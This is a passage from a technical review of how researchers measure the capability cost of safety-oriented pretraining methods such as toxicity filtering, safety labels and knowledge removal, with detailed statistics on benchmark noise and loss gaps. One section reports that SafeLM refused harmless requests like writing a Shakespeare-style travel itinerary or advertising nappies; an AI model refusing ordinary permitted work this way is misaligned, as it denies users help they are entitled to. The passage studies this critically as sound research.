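But the reported spread seems to be an average of the spreads on the separate tasks, which overstates how much the overall average varies. If the tasks vary independently, the toxicity baseline's average has a spread of about 0.4 instead of 0.74. By the same calculation, the difference between filtering and the baseline has a standard error of about 0.26 points, so filtering's deficit of 1.1 points is roughly four standard errors. Conditional training's deficit is about two and a half standard errors. On MNLI alone, conditional training scored 76.2 and the baseline scored 77.9, with spreads of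 only 0.17 and 0.28. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance in fine-tuning.

Luck in pretraining is harder to exclude, because the restarts repeated only the fine-tuning and each objective had a single pretrained model per task. The personal-information results give some idea of how large its effect might be. Reward-weighted regression used $\beta = 10$ there, and the reward was minus the number of detected items per character. Even a sentence with one item every ten characters would get a weight of $e^{-0.01}$, or 0.99, so by the formula the model had almost the same objective as the baseline. It also had the same learning rate and batch size, yet it scored 2.0 points lower, with the widest spread of any model in the table. Either nearly identical pretraining runs can differ by that much, or the training program did something the formula leaves out. Until someone repeats the pretraining,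 a difference of about one point is weak evidence that an objective reduces capability.

### Toxicity and quality filters at 1.5 billion parameters

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues fine-tuned much larger models. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of C4 and the Pile that differed in age, sources or filtering. Their toxicity filters removed documents above a chosen Perspective score. Their quality filters removed documents that a classifier found least like Wikipedia, books and selected websites.

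The thresholds are not comparable with those in Welbl and colleagues' study. A Perspective threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of the data here, far more than it would have removed in their study. This is at least partly because this version of C4 still contained pages with words from a list of vulgar terms.

The researchers fine-tuned the models to answer questions and, separately, to identify toxic text, using the same settings for every model within each kind of task. They also measured how often the models wrote toxic text without fine-tuning. The table shows percentage changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

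| Training data | Data left | Question answering | Identifying toxicity | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity threshold 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Toxicity threshold 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Toxicity threshold 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Least toxic documents removed | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| Quality threshold 0.9 | 73% | +1.2 | +1.2 | +11.1 |
| Quality threshold 0.7 | 46% | +0.7 | +1.8 | +9.6 |

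The researchers suggest that toxicity filtering may have hurt question answering by reducing the amount of training text. But the quality filter that left 73% of the data improved question answering, while the toxicity filter that left 76% made it worse. This suggests that the kind of text removed mattered more than the amount.

One possible reason is that the toxic documents contained useful writing. Documents that the classifier rated highly toxic were longer than average and scored higher on text quality than those it rated least toxic. In the Pile, books scored unusually high on both toxicity and text quality.

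The results on identifying toxicity are more surprising, because fine-tuning gave every model labelled examples of the kind of text the filter had removed, but these didn't make up for the loss. The researchers measured the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic example a higher toxicity score than a harmless one. With the strictest filter, this fell from 91.2% to 89.4% on Social Bias Frames, a set of posts with offensive implications, and from 84.2% to 75.6% on the fourth round of DynaHate, a set designed to be difficult for classifiers. Welbl and colleagues' toxicity detector had also become less accurate after strict filtering.

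Small differences in this study are also uncertain, since the researchers trained each model only once. The paper twice lists results for the model trained on all of C4, and its score on Social Bias Frames is 91.2 in one place and 93.1 in the other. A change of one or two points on a single dataset could therefore be noise. The 8.6-point fall on DynaHate is much larger, and toxicity identification also got worse when the researchers filtered the Pile.

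### How fine-tuning can repair or hide a deficit

During fine-tuning, a model can learn from a task's training set what it didn't learn in pretraining. On SST-2, a sentiment classification task, the untrained network reached 79.9 after fine-tuning, compared with 89.0 for the toxicity baseline. An altered model that had lost everything it gained from pretraining would therefore score only about nine points lower on this task. On STS-B, where models rate how similar two sentences are, the difference is 48 points. An average over tasks therefore depends heavily on the few where pretraining matters most, and a study that used only sentiment classification would miss most of the damage.

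But fine-tuning doesn't always remove the deficit. Longpre and colleagues also pretrained models on web text from different years and fine-tuned them on dated news, tweets and scientific papers. Each year of mismatch between the pretraining text and the test lowered the scores of the 1.5-billion-parameter models by an average of 0.4 points, even after fine-tuning. For models with 20 million parameters, the average drop was less than 0.1 points. If filtering follows the same pattern, experiments on small models may not reveal a deficit that larger models would have.

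A classification task also doesn't test how well a model writes, so a model that repeats itself or loses track of an argument can still label sentences correctly. GLUE scores don't measure what a model forgets during fine-tuning either, because researchers test each fine-tuned copy only on the task it has just learned.

### Models that are hard to fine-tune

The score also depends on how well a model withstands further training, which can differ from its ability beforehand. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints (saved copies) from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one to follow instructions, choosing the learning rate that gave the best instruction-following score. They then tested instruction following and ten general benchmarks, and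 averaged the results over three fine-tuning runs.

Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always improved scores. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with human preference ratings, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its general performance fell to the level of a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens. The researchers call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

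The checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate kept falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and reduced the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, the rise in perplexity on C4 grew steadily with the length of pretraining. The rise caused by adding random noise to the parameters also grew with the length of pretraining.

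Choosing the best learning rate for each model helped only in some cases. Even with tuned rates, models with very long pretraining did worse on RTE (a GLUE task) and on a question-classification task. On several other tasks, they learned the new material but lost more of their general ability.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain the fragility with an approximation. If fine-tuning changes the parameters by $\Delta$, the loss on pretraining text rises by about

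$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature of that loss in the direction of the change. A model with high curvature sits in a narrow valley, where a small step sideways raises the loss a lot. Doubling the curvature doubles the forgetting, and doubling the size of the change quadruples it. The approximation holds only for small changes.

The study compared models pretrained with an ordinary optimiser to models pretrained with one that favours flatter minima of the loss. For models with 60 million parameters and 192 billion training tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 with the ordinary optimiser and by 0.1 with the other, at the same loss on code. Before fine-tuning, the models trained for flatter minima had a similar or worse pretraining loss.

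An effect of this size could reverse a comparison between an altered model and its baseline. Suppose filtering raises a model's loss on ordinary text by 0.05 nats, but the filtered model also happens to be in a flatter region of the loss landscape. If fine-tuning then raises its loss by 0.1 nats and the baseline's by 0.5, the filtered model's loss ends up 0.35 nats lower than the baseline's. Its designers might conclude that filtering improved the model, when the whole advantage came from the optimiser.

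The causes of overtraining are still in dispute. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute it to the falling learning rate in pretraining more than to the number of tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held the rate constant and then reduced it, forgetting after fine-tuning increased suddenly when the reduction began. The timing suggests a link, but they describe the evidence as correlational. It is also unclear how their explanation fits the controlled experiments, where every model finished at a rate of zero and longer training still made models more fragile. One possibility is that the longer runs spent more steps at low rates.

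Scores after fine-tuning also depend on the fine-tuning method. Rofin and colleagues found that models trained to the same fine-tuning loss kept more of their general ability if the learning rate was low. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) reduced the effects of overtraining in OLMo-1B by mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, or by changing gradually from the pretraining objective to the fine-tuning objective. A comparison of two pretrained models could therefore have different results under two reasonable fine-tuning recipes.

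Overtraining probably had little effect on the 2023 experiments. OLMo-1B's scores after fine-tuning began to fall once pretraining passed about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter, while Korbak and colleagues used 27 per parameter. Springer and colleagues saw no decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter, so larger models may also decline with more training. Differences in learning rate and batch size, such as those in the 2023 study, can change a model's curvature even without overtraining.

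Random variation in fine-tuning can also depend on pretraining. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports fine-tuning checkpoints from 20,000 to 2 million pretraining steps on five GLUE tasks, with small disturbances along the way. Longer pretraining sometimes made the outcome less stable. A wide spread across restarts, such as the 4.5 points for reward-weighted regression on QNLI, may therefore reflect a property of the pretrained model as well as measurement noise.

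Alignment-shaped pretraining can also be designed to make fine-tuning easier. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that mixing post-training data into pretraining helped models retain what they had learned from that data after a further round of fine-tuning. The models also kept more of their original pretraining performance. An altered model whose added documents resemble the later fine-tuning data may gain in the same way. This gain would benefit anyone using the same recipe, but it might not carry over to other tasks.

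### What has replaced GLUE

Current models score too high on GLUE for it to distinguish them well, and developers now rarely fine-tune a model to classify sentences. They usually train it to follow instructions, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The closest modern equivalent of the GLUE protocol is to give the altered model and its baseline the same post-training and compare the results.

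*EvoLM* (2025) applies this approach to models of 1 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers scored the models after fine-tuning on 100,000 examples and again after reinforcement learning. Further pretraining on specialised text gradually lowered the models' general scores. When the researchers mixed in some general text to limit the forgetting, fine-tuned performance on the specialised tasks rose until about 32 billion tokens and then levelled off. Testing only the specialised tasks would not have revealed the drop in general scores.

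Developers also publish results at several stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) evaluates a base model separately from the "Think" and "Instruct" versions made from it, which specialise in reasoning and conversation. Evaluating an altered model and its baseline at each stage would show whether a gap between their scores shrinks during post-training or only appears then.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may look better than another only because its training contained more material resembling the test. They correct for this by fine-tuning every model on the same task data before scoring it. The same problem can affect evaluations of alignment-shaped pretraining. If the added documents contain questions and answers, the altered model has been trained on the test format and the baseline has not.

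Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied this idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Benchmarks meant to test similar skills often rank models differently, but the rankings agreed more once every model had received the same fine-tuning for each benchmark. This suggests that fine-tuned scores are less affected by the quirks of individual tests.

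This method needs training examples for every benchmark, and many newer benchmarks don't provide them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses reinforcement learning at test time instead of labelled examples. The procedure made model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, more consistent. On a reasoning benchmark, it was more stable than ordinary fine-tuning.

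Fine-tuning every model identically has the same weakness as the GLUE protocol, because the recipe may suit the baseline better. To address this, Watts and colleagues fine-tune each pretrained model at many learning rates, from one millionth to one hundredth. They plot the loss on the new task against the loss on pretraining text and compare the best trade-offs each model can reach. If the altered model's curve is worse everywhere, a badly chosen learning rate is an unlikely explanation. The method takes a lot of compute. Their study needed more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs, all but a few on models with at most 150 million parameters.

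## Benchmark scores without fine-tuning

Testing a pretrained model without fine-tuning avoids the need for labelled training examples for every task, and it gives the model no chance to relearn part of any capability it lost. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains only the question. In a few-shot test, it also contains some solved examples, which show the model the format without changing its parameters.

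### How the scoring works

A model fresh from pretraining may continue a question with more questions, so researchers usually compare probabilities instead of reading its reply. The standard software appends each candidate answer to the question and picks the one with the lowest loss, as Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*. For a question $q$ with candidates $a_1, \ldots, a_k$, the model's choice is

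$$\hat a = \arg\max_{i}\; \ln p_\theta(a_i \mid q)$$

Some versions of multiple-choice tests correct for answer length, because a long answer has a lower total probability than a short one. Others list the options in the prompt and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. In tests of mathematics, programming or following instructions, the model writes an answer and a program checks it.

Only the order of the candidates matters, so a change that raises the loss of every candidate equally has no effect on the score. If the baseline has a loss of 10 nats on the right answer and 12 on the best wrong one, an altered model with losses of 11 and 13 still answers correctly. This makes benchmark scores less sensitive than loss or KL divergence to intended changes in style, but such changes can still lower scores. If the right answer to a history question is that a king was murdered, a model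 trained to avoid violent text may give that answer less probability than a wrong one.

Most recent studies of alignment-shaped pretraining report benchmark scores instead of loss or KL, probably for practical reasons. Benchmarks need no training data or access to a stronger model's probabilities, and they work for models with different tokenisers. They also suit chat models, whose loss on web text means little after post-training. Tice and colleagues used them for a narrower purpose, to make sure that differences in their alignment tests did not come from differences in ability.

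### LAMBADA and HumanEval in the early experiments

LAMBADA's passages come from novels, and people can guess the final word only if they have read the whole passage. Welbl and colleagues found that their strictest toxicity filter lowered accuracy on it from 50.1% to 34.9%. The test has about 5,000 passages, so a 15-point fall is far too large to be due to chance in which passages were chosen. It also looks much worse than the 0.17-nat loss gap on the least toxic web pages. One possible reason is that the filter removed a lot of fiction, since Longpre and colleagues found that books score unusually high on toxicity. A test built from encyclopedia articles might have shown a smaller fall.

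Korbak and colleagues chose tests on which an ordinary model with only 124 million parameters could do reasonably well. For the toxicity and personal information tasks, they used LAMBADA. Conditional training scored slightly higher than the baseline on both tasks, while most other objectives scored lower, especially on toxicity. Unlikelihood training matched the baseline on personal information but had very low accuracy on toxicity. It penalizes the most predictable words most heavily, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict such a word, so the test may be unusually difficult for models trained this way.

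For the Python models they used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests. They reported pass@10 and pass@100, the chance that at least one of 10 or 100 attempts passes. If a model solves a problem on a share $s$ of its attempts,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-s)^k$$

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a pass@10 of 40% and a pass@100 of 99%. A model that succeeds on half of its attempts scores above 99% on both. Allowing many attempts can therefore hide a large difference in reliability.

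The altered models fell further behind the baseline here than on LAMBADA. Only the filtered model matched the baseline, and only at pass@100, which suggests that it could solve about as many problems but needed more attempts. Filtering and the two reward-weighted methods matched or beat conditional training, and unlikelihood training did worst.

The test format may have lowered conditional training's HumanEval score. The researchers put one "good" tag at the start and blocked both tags after that, so the model had to write whole functions without the line-by-line tags it had trained on. When they sampled code to check its style, they let the model write a "good" tag before each line and then removed the tags. Repeating HumanEval that way would show how much of the deficit came from the format.

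### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues compared the general abilities of five of their 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The baseline used unaltered text, and one model used text with most discussion of AI removed. The other three received synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, either throughout training, only in the last 9% of it, or only in a final billion tokens. All five then had the same general post-training, with no separate fine-tuning for each benchmark. The table shows their scores in per cent.

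| Benchmark | Baseline | Filtered | Added throughout | Added in last 9% | Added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53 | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 85 | 83 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 35 | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 66 | 65 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
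| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33 | 28 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 49 | 48 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

The researchers conclude that the added documents lower the average score by at most 4 points. Averaging the individual scores gives 49.3 for the baseline and 44.7 for the worst model, a drop of 4.6 points. The 4-point figure apparently comes from subtracting averages that were already rounded.

They also describe MMLU scores as largely unaffected, but these fell by 6 points in both models that received the documents late. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the choice of questions cannot explain a fall of that size.

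Their main explanation is that the developers of the web collection had tuned it heavily on several of these benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC-Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, so almost any added text would move the model away from a mixture chosen to score well. They also mention that the model with documents added throughout saw its data in a different order. Another run with the same share of synthetic documents on an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would test both explanations, because any drop in that model's scores could not come from alignment content.

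### Removing dangerous knowledge

The baseline in that study began as a model from an earlier project, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which filtered out biology text that could help someone make a weapon and compared the resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models with one trained on unfiltered data. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, or 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in the final stage. A weaker version used a classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged, and removed 5.0% there. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens.

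The tests of general ability were PIQA, LAMBADA, HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene) and two parts of MMLU, one covering the 53 subjects outside biology and medical genetics and the other covering high-school and college biology. The tests showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

Testing ordinary biology separately is a good choice, for the same reason that Rathi and Radford measured loss on biology apart from loss on medicine. The two biology subjects are the part of the test most likely to show collateral loss, but they contain only about 450 questions between them, so their scores are the least precise. At an accuracy of 60%, the standard error of one model's score is 2.3 points.

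O'Brien and colleagues also found that multiple-choice questions can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. On their test of dangerous knowledge, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they hid the options and scored each answer separately. The filtered models dropped to chance on this second version but stayed above chance on ordinary multiple choice. General benchmarks may contain similar clues, in which case a model could lose knowledge and keep part of its score.

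### Inserting safety labels

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted a short safety judgment after every passage of up to 100 words in the pretraining text. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, and a baseline on the same collection without the judgments. They compared both with SafeLM, a public model of the same size and architecture from *Safety Pretraining*, which combines filtering, rewriting and tagging.

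| Test | Baseline | Safety labels | SafeLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six knowledge and common-sense tests | 47.6 | 46.8 | 51.7 |
| IFEval, strict scoring | 27.4 | 28.1 | 13.1 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 23.3 | 22.3 | 38.0 |
| AlpacaEval, helpfulness | 93.7 | 96.0 | 88.7 |

The six tests were ARC-Easy, the harder ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and PIQA. The labels lowered the average score by 0.8 points. The researchers call the two models comparable, and little in the other results contradicts this. AlpacaEval used 300 requests, so the one-point difference in win rate comes from three answers.

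SafeLM's high average cannot show how much the method in *Safety Pretraining* reduces capability, because SafeLM was trained on about six times as many tokens as the other two models. A fair estimate would need an ordinary model trained on as much text. The lower rows are more informative, because extra data should have helped there too. SafeLM scored about half as high as the baseline on following instructions, which Li and colleagues attribute to refusals of harmless requests. For example, it refused to write a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare and to help advertise nappies. A multiple-choice test scored by probabilities cannot detect this fault, because the model has no opportunity to refuse.

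The same researchers found that filtering reduced capability much more in an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. They wanted a 135-million-parameter model to describe what drugs do, including harmful side effects, but never to name a drug that would cause a given harm. Removing all mention of harmful outcomes made the model safe but cut its accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. The drop was so large partly because some permitted questions were about side effects, which the filter had removed. A general benchmark has few questions on any one filter's subject, so an equally serious loss might hardly change the average score.

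All three of these recent studies assess general ability using only task scores, without held-out loss. The reported results therefore don't show whether Tice and colleagues' 11-point drops on ARC-Easy and PIQA came with a large loss gap or almost none.

### Guessing and the floor

A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

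$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

On a four-choice test, a weak model that knows 4% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 28%. If filtering removes half of that knowledge, the score falls to 26.5%, a drop that could easily go undetected on a test of 1,000 questions. A stronger model that knows 60% of the answers scores 70%, and losing half of its knowledge would lower its score to 47.5%, a drop fifteen times as large.

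As with GLUE, a drop looks larger as a share of the baseline's advantage over guessing. On Li and colleagues' six tests, guessing would average about 28%, so the baseline's advantage is about 19 points and the safety labels reduce it by 4%. On Tice and colleagues' seven tests, guessing would average about 14% if it scored zero on the open-ended ones. The largest average drop is then about 13% of the baseline's advantage. The model with that drop fell from 66% to 55% on PIQA, which has two options per question, and so lost more than two thirds of the advantage over guessing.

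### Sampling error and luck in training

Even well above the floor, a score is an estimate from a limited set of questions. If a model answers a share $p$ of $N$ questions correctly, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For an accuracy of 0.5 on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.6 points. The difference between two such scores would have a standard error of 2.2 points if the models' errors were unrelated. But both models answer the same questions, which reduces the noise, as shared samples do for KL. If exactly one model is right on a share $d$ of the $N$ questions, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d/N}$, or 1.4 points when $d = 20\%$.

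A comparison on 1,000 questions can't reliably detect a one-point cost. Such a cost would mean, for instance, that the baseline alone was right on 105 questions and the altered model alone on 95. A fair coin tossed 200 times often gives a split at least that uneven. If the models disagreed at the same rate, it would take about 8,000 questions for a one-point difference to be twice its standard error.

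Benchmark scores vary with the random seed used in pretraining, and adding test questions does not reduce that variation. Kim and colleagues trained models three times with different seeds, which few studies have the resources to do. For ordinary 1.34-billion-parameter models trained on 70 billion tokens of educational web text, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.41 points on an average of seven tests and 1.06 points on an average of four others. For models with 3.33 billion parameters, the figures were 0.09 and 0.49. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but it helps in judging studies that trained each kind of model only once.

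Based on the seven-test figure, two ordinary models of the smaller size would typically differ by about 0.6 points (0.41 × √2). The 0.8-point drop that Li and colleagues found, on similar tests and a model of similar size, could therefore easily be chance. The drop of almost 5 points in Tice and colleagues' worst model is harder to explain this way, although their tests and post-training were different. The filtered model's 5-point drop on CUTE is more doubtful, because it is hard to see why removing text about AI would make a model worse at spelling.

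### What an average hides

Averaging several benchmarks reduces noise because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel, but real gains and losses can cancel too. The model that received documents in the last 9% of training lost 6 points on MMLU and 8 on PIQA but gained 2 on GSM8K, and its average fell by only 2 points.

Averaging can also make a large fall on one test look small. An 11-point fall on one of seven benchmarks lowers the average by 1.6 points. In the model with documents added throughout, ARC-Easy and PIQA account for about 70% of the total decline, while IFEval did not change. That decline would matter more to someone who needs practical common sense from the model than to someone who needs it to follow instructions.

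Benchmarks with scores near the floor dilute the result further. All five models scored 10% or 11% on PopQA, so forgetting every fact in the test would have lowered a model's average by at most 1.6 points.

### No significant drop and a bounded drop

A finding of no significant drop may still be compatible with a serious loss, especially when the test is imprecise. Suppose an altered model scores 0.5 points below its baseline and the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the drop then runs from about −2.3 to 3.3 points, so the data are compatible with no change but also with a true drop of 3 points.

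To show that a cost is small, researchers need to choose a limit beforehand and check that the whole plausible range lies below it. With an observed drop $\hat\delta$, a standard error $s$ and a limit $m$, the usual one-sided test at the 5% level requires

$$\hat\delta + 1.645\,s < m$$

If the observed drop is exactly zero and the limit is 1 point, the standard error must be below about 0.6 points. With $d = 20\%$, that requires roughly 5,400 questions. The variation between seeds in Kim and colleagues' smaller models would alone account for almost all of this permitted error, so a convincing result at that size would need several pretraining runs of each kind.

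None of the recent studies sets such a limit for its general benchmarks. Tice and colleagues report a drop of "at most" 4 points, but that is the largest average drop they saw in their own models, and a new run of the same recipe could show a larger one. O'Brien and colleagues' report of no degradation likewise describes only what they observed. The agreement among several tests is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a drop of a point or two.

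### Word overlap with the training corpus

A benchmark score also depends on how closely the training text resembles the benchmark. To measure the resemblance, Kim and colleagues compared word frequencies. Let $Q(w)$ be the share of a benchmark's words that are the word $w$, and $P(w)$ the same share in the training corpus. They calculated the cross-entropy

$$H(Q,P) = -\sum_w Q(w)\,\log_2 P(w)$$

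which is low when the benchmark's common words are also common in the corpus. It needs only word counts and ignores grammar, meaning and word order.

One study trained models with 3.36 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens from each of three web collections. On all eight benchmarks in its main comparison, the collection with the lower cross-entropy gave the higher accuracy. No collection was best on every benchmark. C4, the oldest, did better than both newer collections on HellaSwag and PIQA, and its word frequencies were closer to those of the two tests.

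The collections also differ in quality and subject matter, so this comparison alone cannot show that word frequencies matter. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment within one collection at a time. They ranked its documents by how much each brought the word frequencies closer to those of seven benchmarks, kept between 20% and 80% of the documents, and trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens of each selection. As the cross-entropy fell, accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose, by about 14 points per bit in one collection and 8 in the other. Average accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no consistent trend.

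Leaked test questions explain little of this gain. At one seed, the strictest selection raised accuracy on the seven benchmarks by 4.1 points. After the researchers removed documents that shared long word sequences with the tests and trained again, 3.4 points remained. However, word frequencies did not predict scores on tests of grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English. It is also unknown whether the effect survives post-training.

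This matters for altered corpora because any filter changes word frequencies. Suppose a filter halves the frequency of words that make up 5% of a benchmark's text. Cross-entropy would rise by up to 0.05 bits. At 8 to 14 points per bit, a rise of 0.05 bits would lower the score by 0.4 to 0.7 points, about as much as Li and colleagues' safety labels did. This estimate is rough because the slopes come from selecting documents to suit the tests, but it suggests that a small drop in score can reflect a changed mix of subjects instead of a general decline in ability.

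The effect can also make an altered model look better than it is. A filter that removes chatty forum pages leaves a larger share of text resembling school science questions, so the model's score on such questions may rise even if it gets worse at everything the benchmarks don't test. O'Brien and colleagues partly guarded against such shifts in their weaker filter by replacing the removed documents with scientific ones that contained blocklisted terms but that their classifier labeled harmless. This kept the share of scientific text similar.

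Word overlap cannot explain the largest falls in Tice and colleagues' table, which are 11 points on ARC-Easy and PIQA. If new documents make up 1% of the data throughout training, any word's share falls by at most 1%, which raises the cross-entropy by no more than 0.015 bits. At 14 points per bit, that would lower a score by at most about 0.2 points.

Researchers could make this check routinely, because counting words takes very little compute compared with pretraining. If the altered corpus is further from a benchmark in vocabulary than the baseline's corpus is, the change in vocabulary may explain part of a lower score. If the two are equally close, that explanation is much less likely.

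## Expressing a loss gap as model size or compute

A loss gap is usually less noisy than a difference in benchmark scores, but a gap of 0.1 nats is hard to interpret by itself. Lowering the loss from 10 nats to 9 takes much less data and compute than lowering it from 3 to 2, as Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Researchers therefore sometimes convert the gap into the size or training compute an ordinary model would need to match the altered model's loss.

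### How the conversion works

Converting a loss gap to model size or compute requires a scaling curve, which shows how the loss of ordinary models falls as they grow. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a review, gives widely used estimates in which loss is proportional to $N^{-0.076}$ for a model with $N$ parameters, and to $C^{-0.050}$ for training compute $C$. Doubling the number of parameters therefore lowers the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss requires about 10,000 times as many parameters, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in size.

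If the loss of ordinary models is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, an altered model with $N$ parameters has the equivalent size

$$N_{\text{eq}} = N\left(\frac{L_{\text{baseline}}}{L_{\text{altered}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If the baseline's loss is 2.4 nats and the gap is 0.1, then with $\alpha = 0.076$ the altered model is equivalent to an ordinary model 58% of its size. If the baseline's loss is 3.5, the same gap gives 69%. Using the compute exponent instead, the altered model is equivalent to an ordinary model trained with 44% of the baseline's compute at a loss of 2.4, and 57% at a loss of 3.5.

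Exponents vary with the test text and the training recipe, so it is safer to measure the curve than to borrow one. Researchers train ordinary models of several sizes, measure each one's loss on the test text, and plot it against the logarithm of size or compute. They then fit a curve, or join neighbouring points with straight lines, and find the place where it reaches the altered model's loss. Between two baselines with sizes $N_1 > N_2$ and losses $L_1 < L_2$, a straight line gives

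$$\ln N_{\text{eq}} = \ln N_1 - \frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_1}{L_2 - L_1}\,\ln\frac{N_1}{N_2}$$

The same loss gap can give very different figures for equivalent size and equivalent compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a baseline half the size uses half the compute if all the baselines trained on the same number of tokens, but a quarter of the compute if the number of tokens grew in proportion to size, as scaling laws usually recommend.

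### The two baselines in the 2021 toxicity experiments

Welbl and colleagues trained ordinary models of two sizes, 1.4 billion and 417 million parameters, the minimum needed to fit a line relating loss to model size. The table gives the approximate equivalent size, in millions of parameters, of the three filtered models, each of which has an actual size of 1,400 million.

| Test text | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.05 |
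|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic C4 pages | 1,210 | 1,270 | 614 |
| WikiText-103 | 1,120 | 960 | 504 |
| All of C4 | 1,100 | 820 | below 417 |
| Most toxic C4 pages | below 417 | below 417 | below 417 |

For the strictest filter on WikiText-103, the loss gap is 0.27 nats, which is 84% of the 0.32-nat difference between the two baselines. Interpolating between the baselines' sizes on a logarithmic scale gives an equivalent size of 504 million parameters. On the least toxic pages, the gap is 68% of the difference between the baselines, which gives 614 million. Rounding in the published losses could put the first estimate between about 485 and 523 million and the second between about 585 and 645 million, so rounding can't explain why the two estimates differ.

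The equivalent size thus depends on the test text. Filtering with threshold 0.1 was equivalent to shrinking the model by 9% on one test and by 41% on another. Welbl and colleagues write that the strictly filtered model roughly matches the 417-million-parameter one. This is fair for loss on all of C4, where the filtered model is slightly worse, but it understates the filtered model's performance on clean text and greatly overstates it on toxic text.

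On the most toxic pages, every filtered model has a higher loss than the small baseline, so its equivalent size can't be interpolated. For the strictest filter, extending the straight line gives about 33 million parameters, while a power law through the same two points gives about 46 million. Neither number describes the model well, because an ordinary model that small would be much worse at everything else.

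Two points give only a rough line, even between the baselines. They can't show whether the curve bends, and chance variation in training the smaller model shifts every result. If its loss on WikiText-103 had been 0.02 nats higher, the strictest filter's equivalent size would have been 535 million parameters instead of 504 million. The slope is at least plausible, since on C4 it implies that doubling the size lowers the loss by 5.6%, close to the 5% in the review.

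### Removing medicine from models of six sizes

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* uses a better-measured curve. Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on a collection of educational web pages, with and without filtering. They trained each model on roughly the amount of text recommended for its size. The filters were meant to remove medical content but keep biology.

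Both filters used a small classifier, which marked either individual medical tokens or whole medical documents. The document classifier marked 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical, so document filtering removed a lot of harmless text. It also let medical text through, because only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens.

For each filtered model, the researchers estimated how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on medical articles. They did this by joining the ordinary models' results with straight lines on a plot with logarithmic axes. When they replaced medical tokens in the training data with a blank marker, the 1.8-billion-parameter model matched an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of its compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

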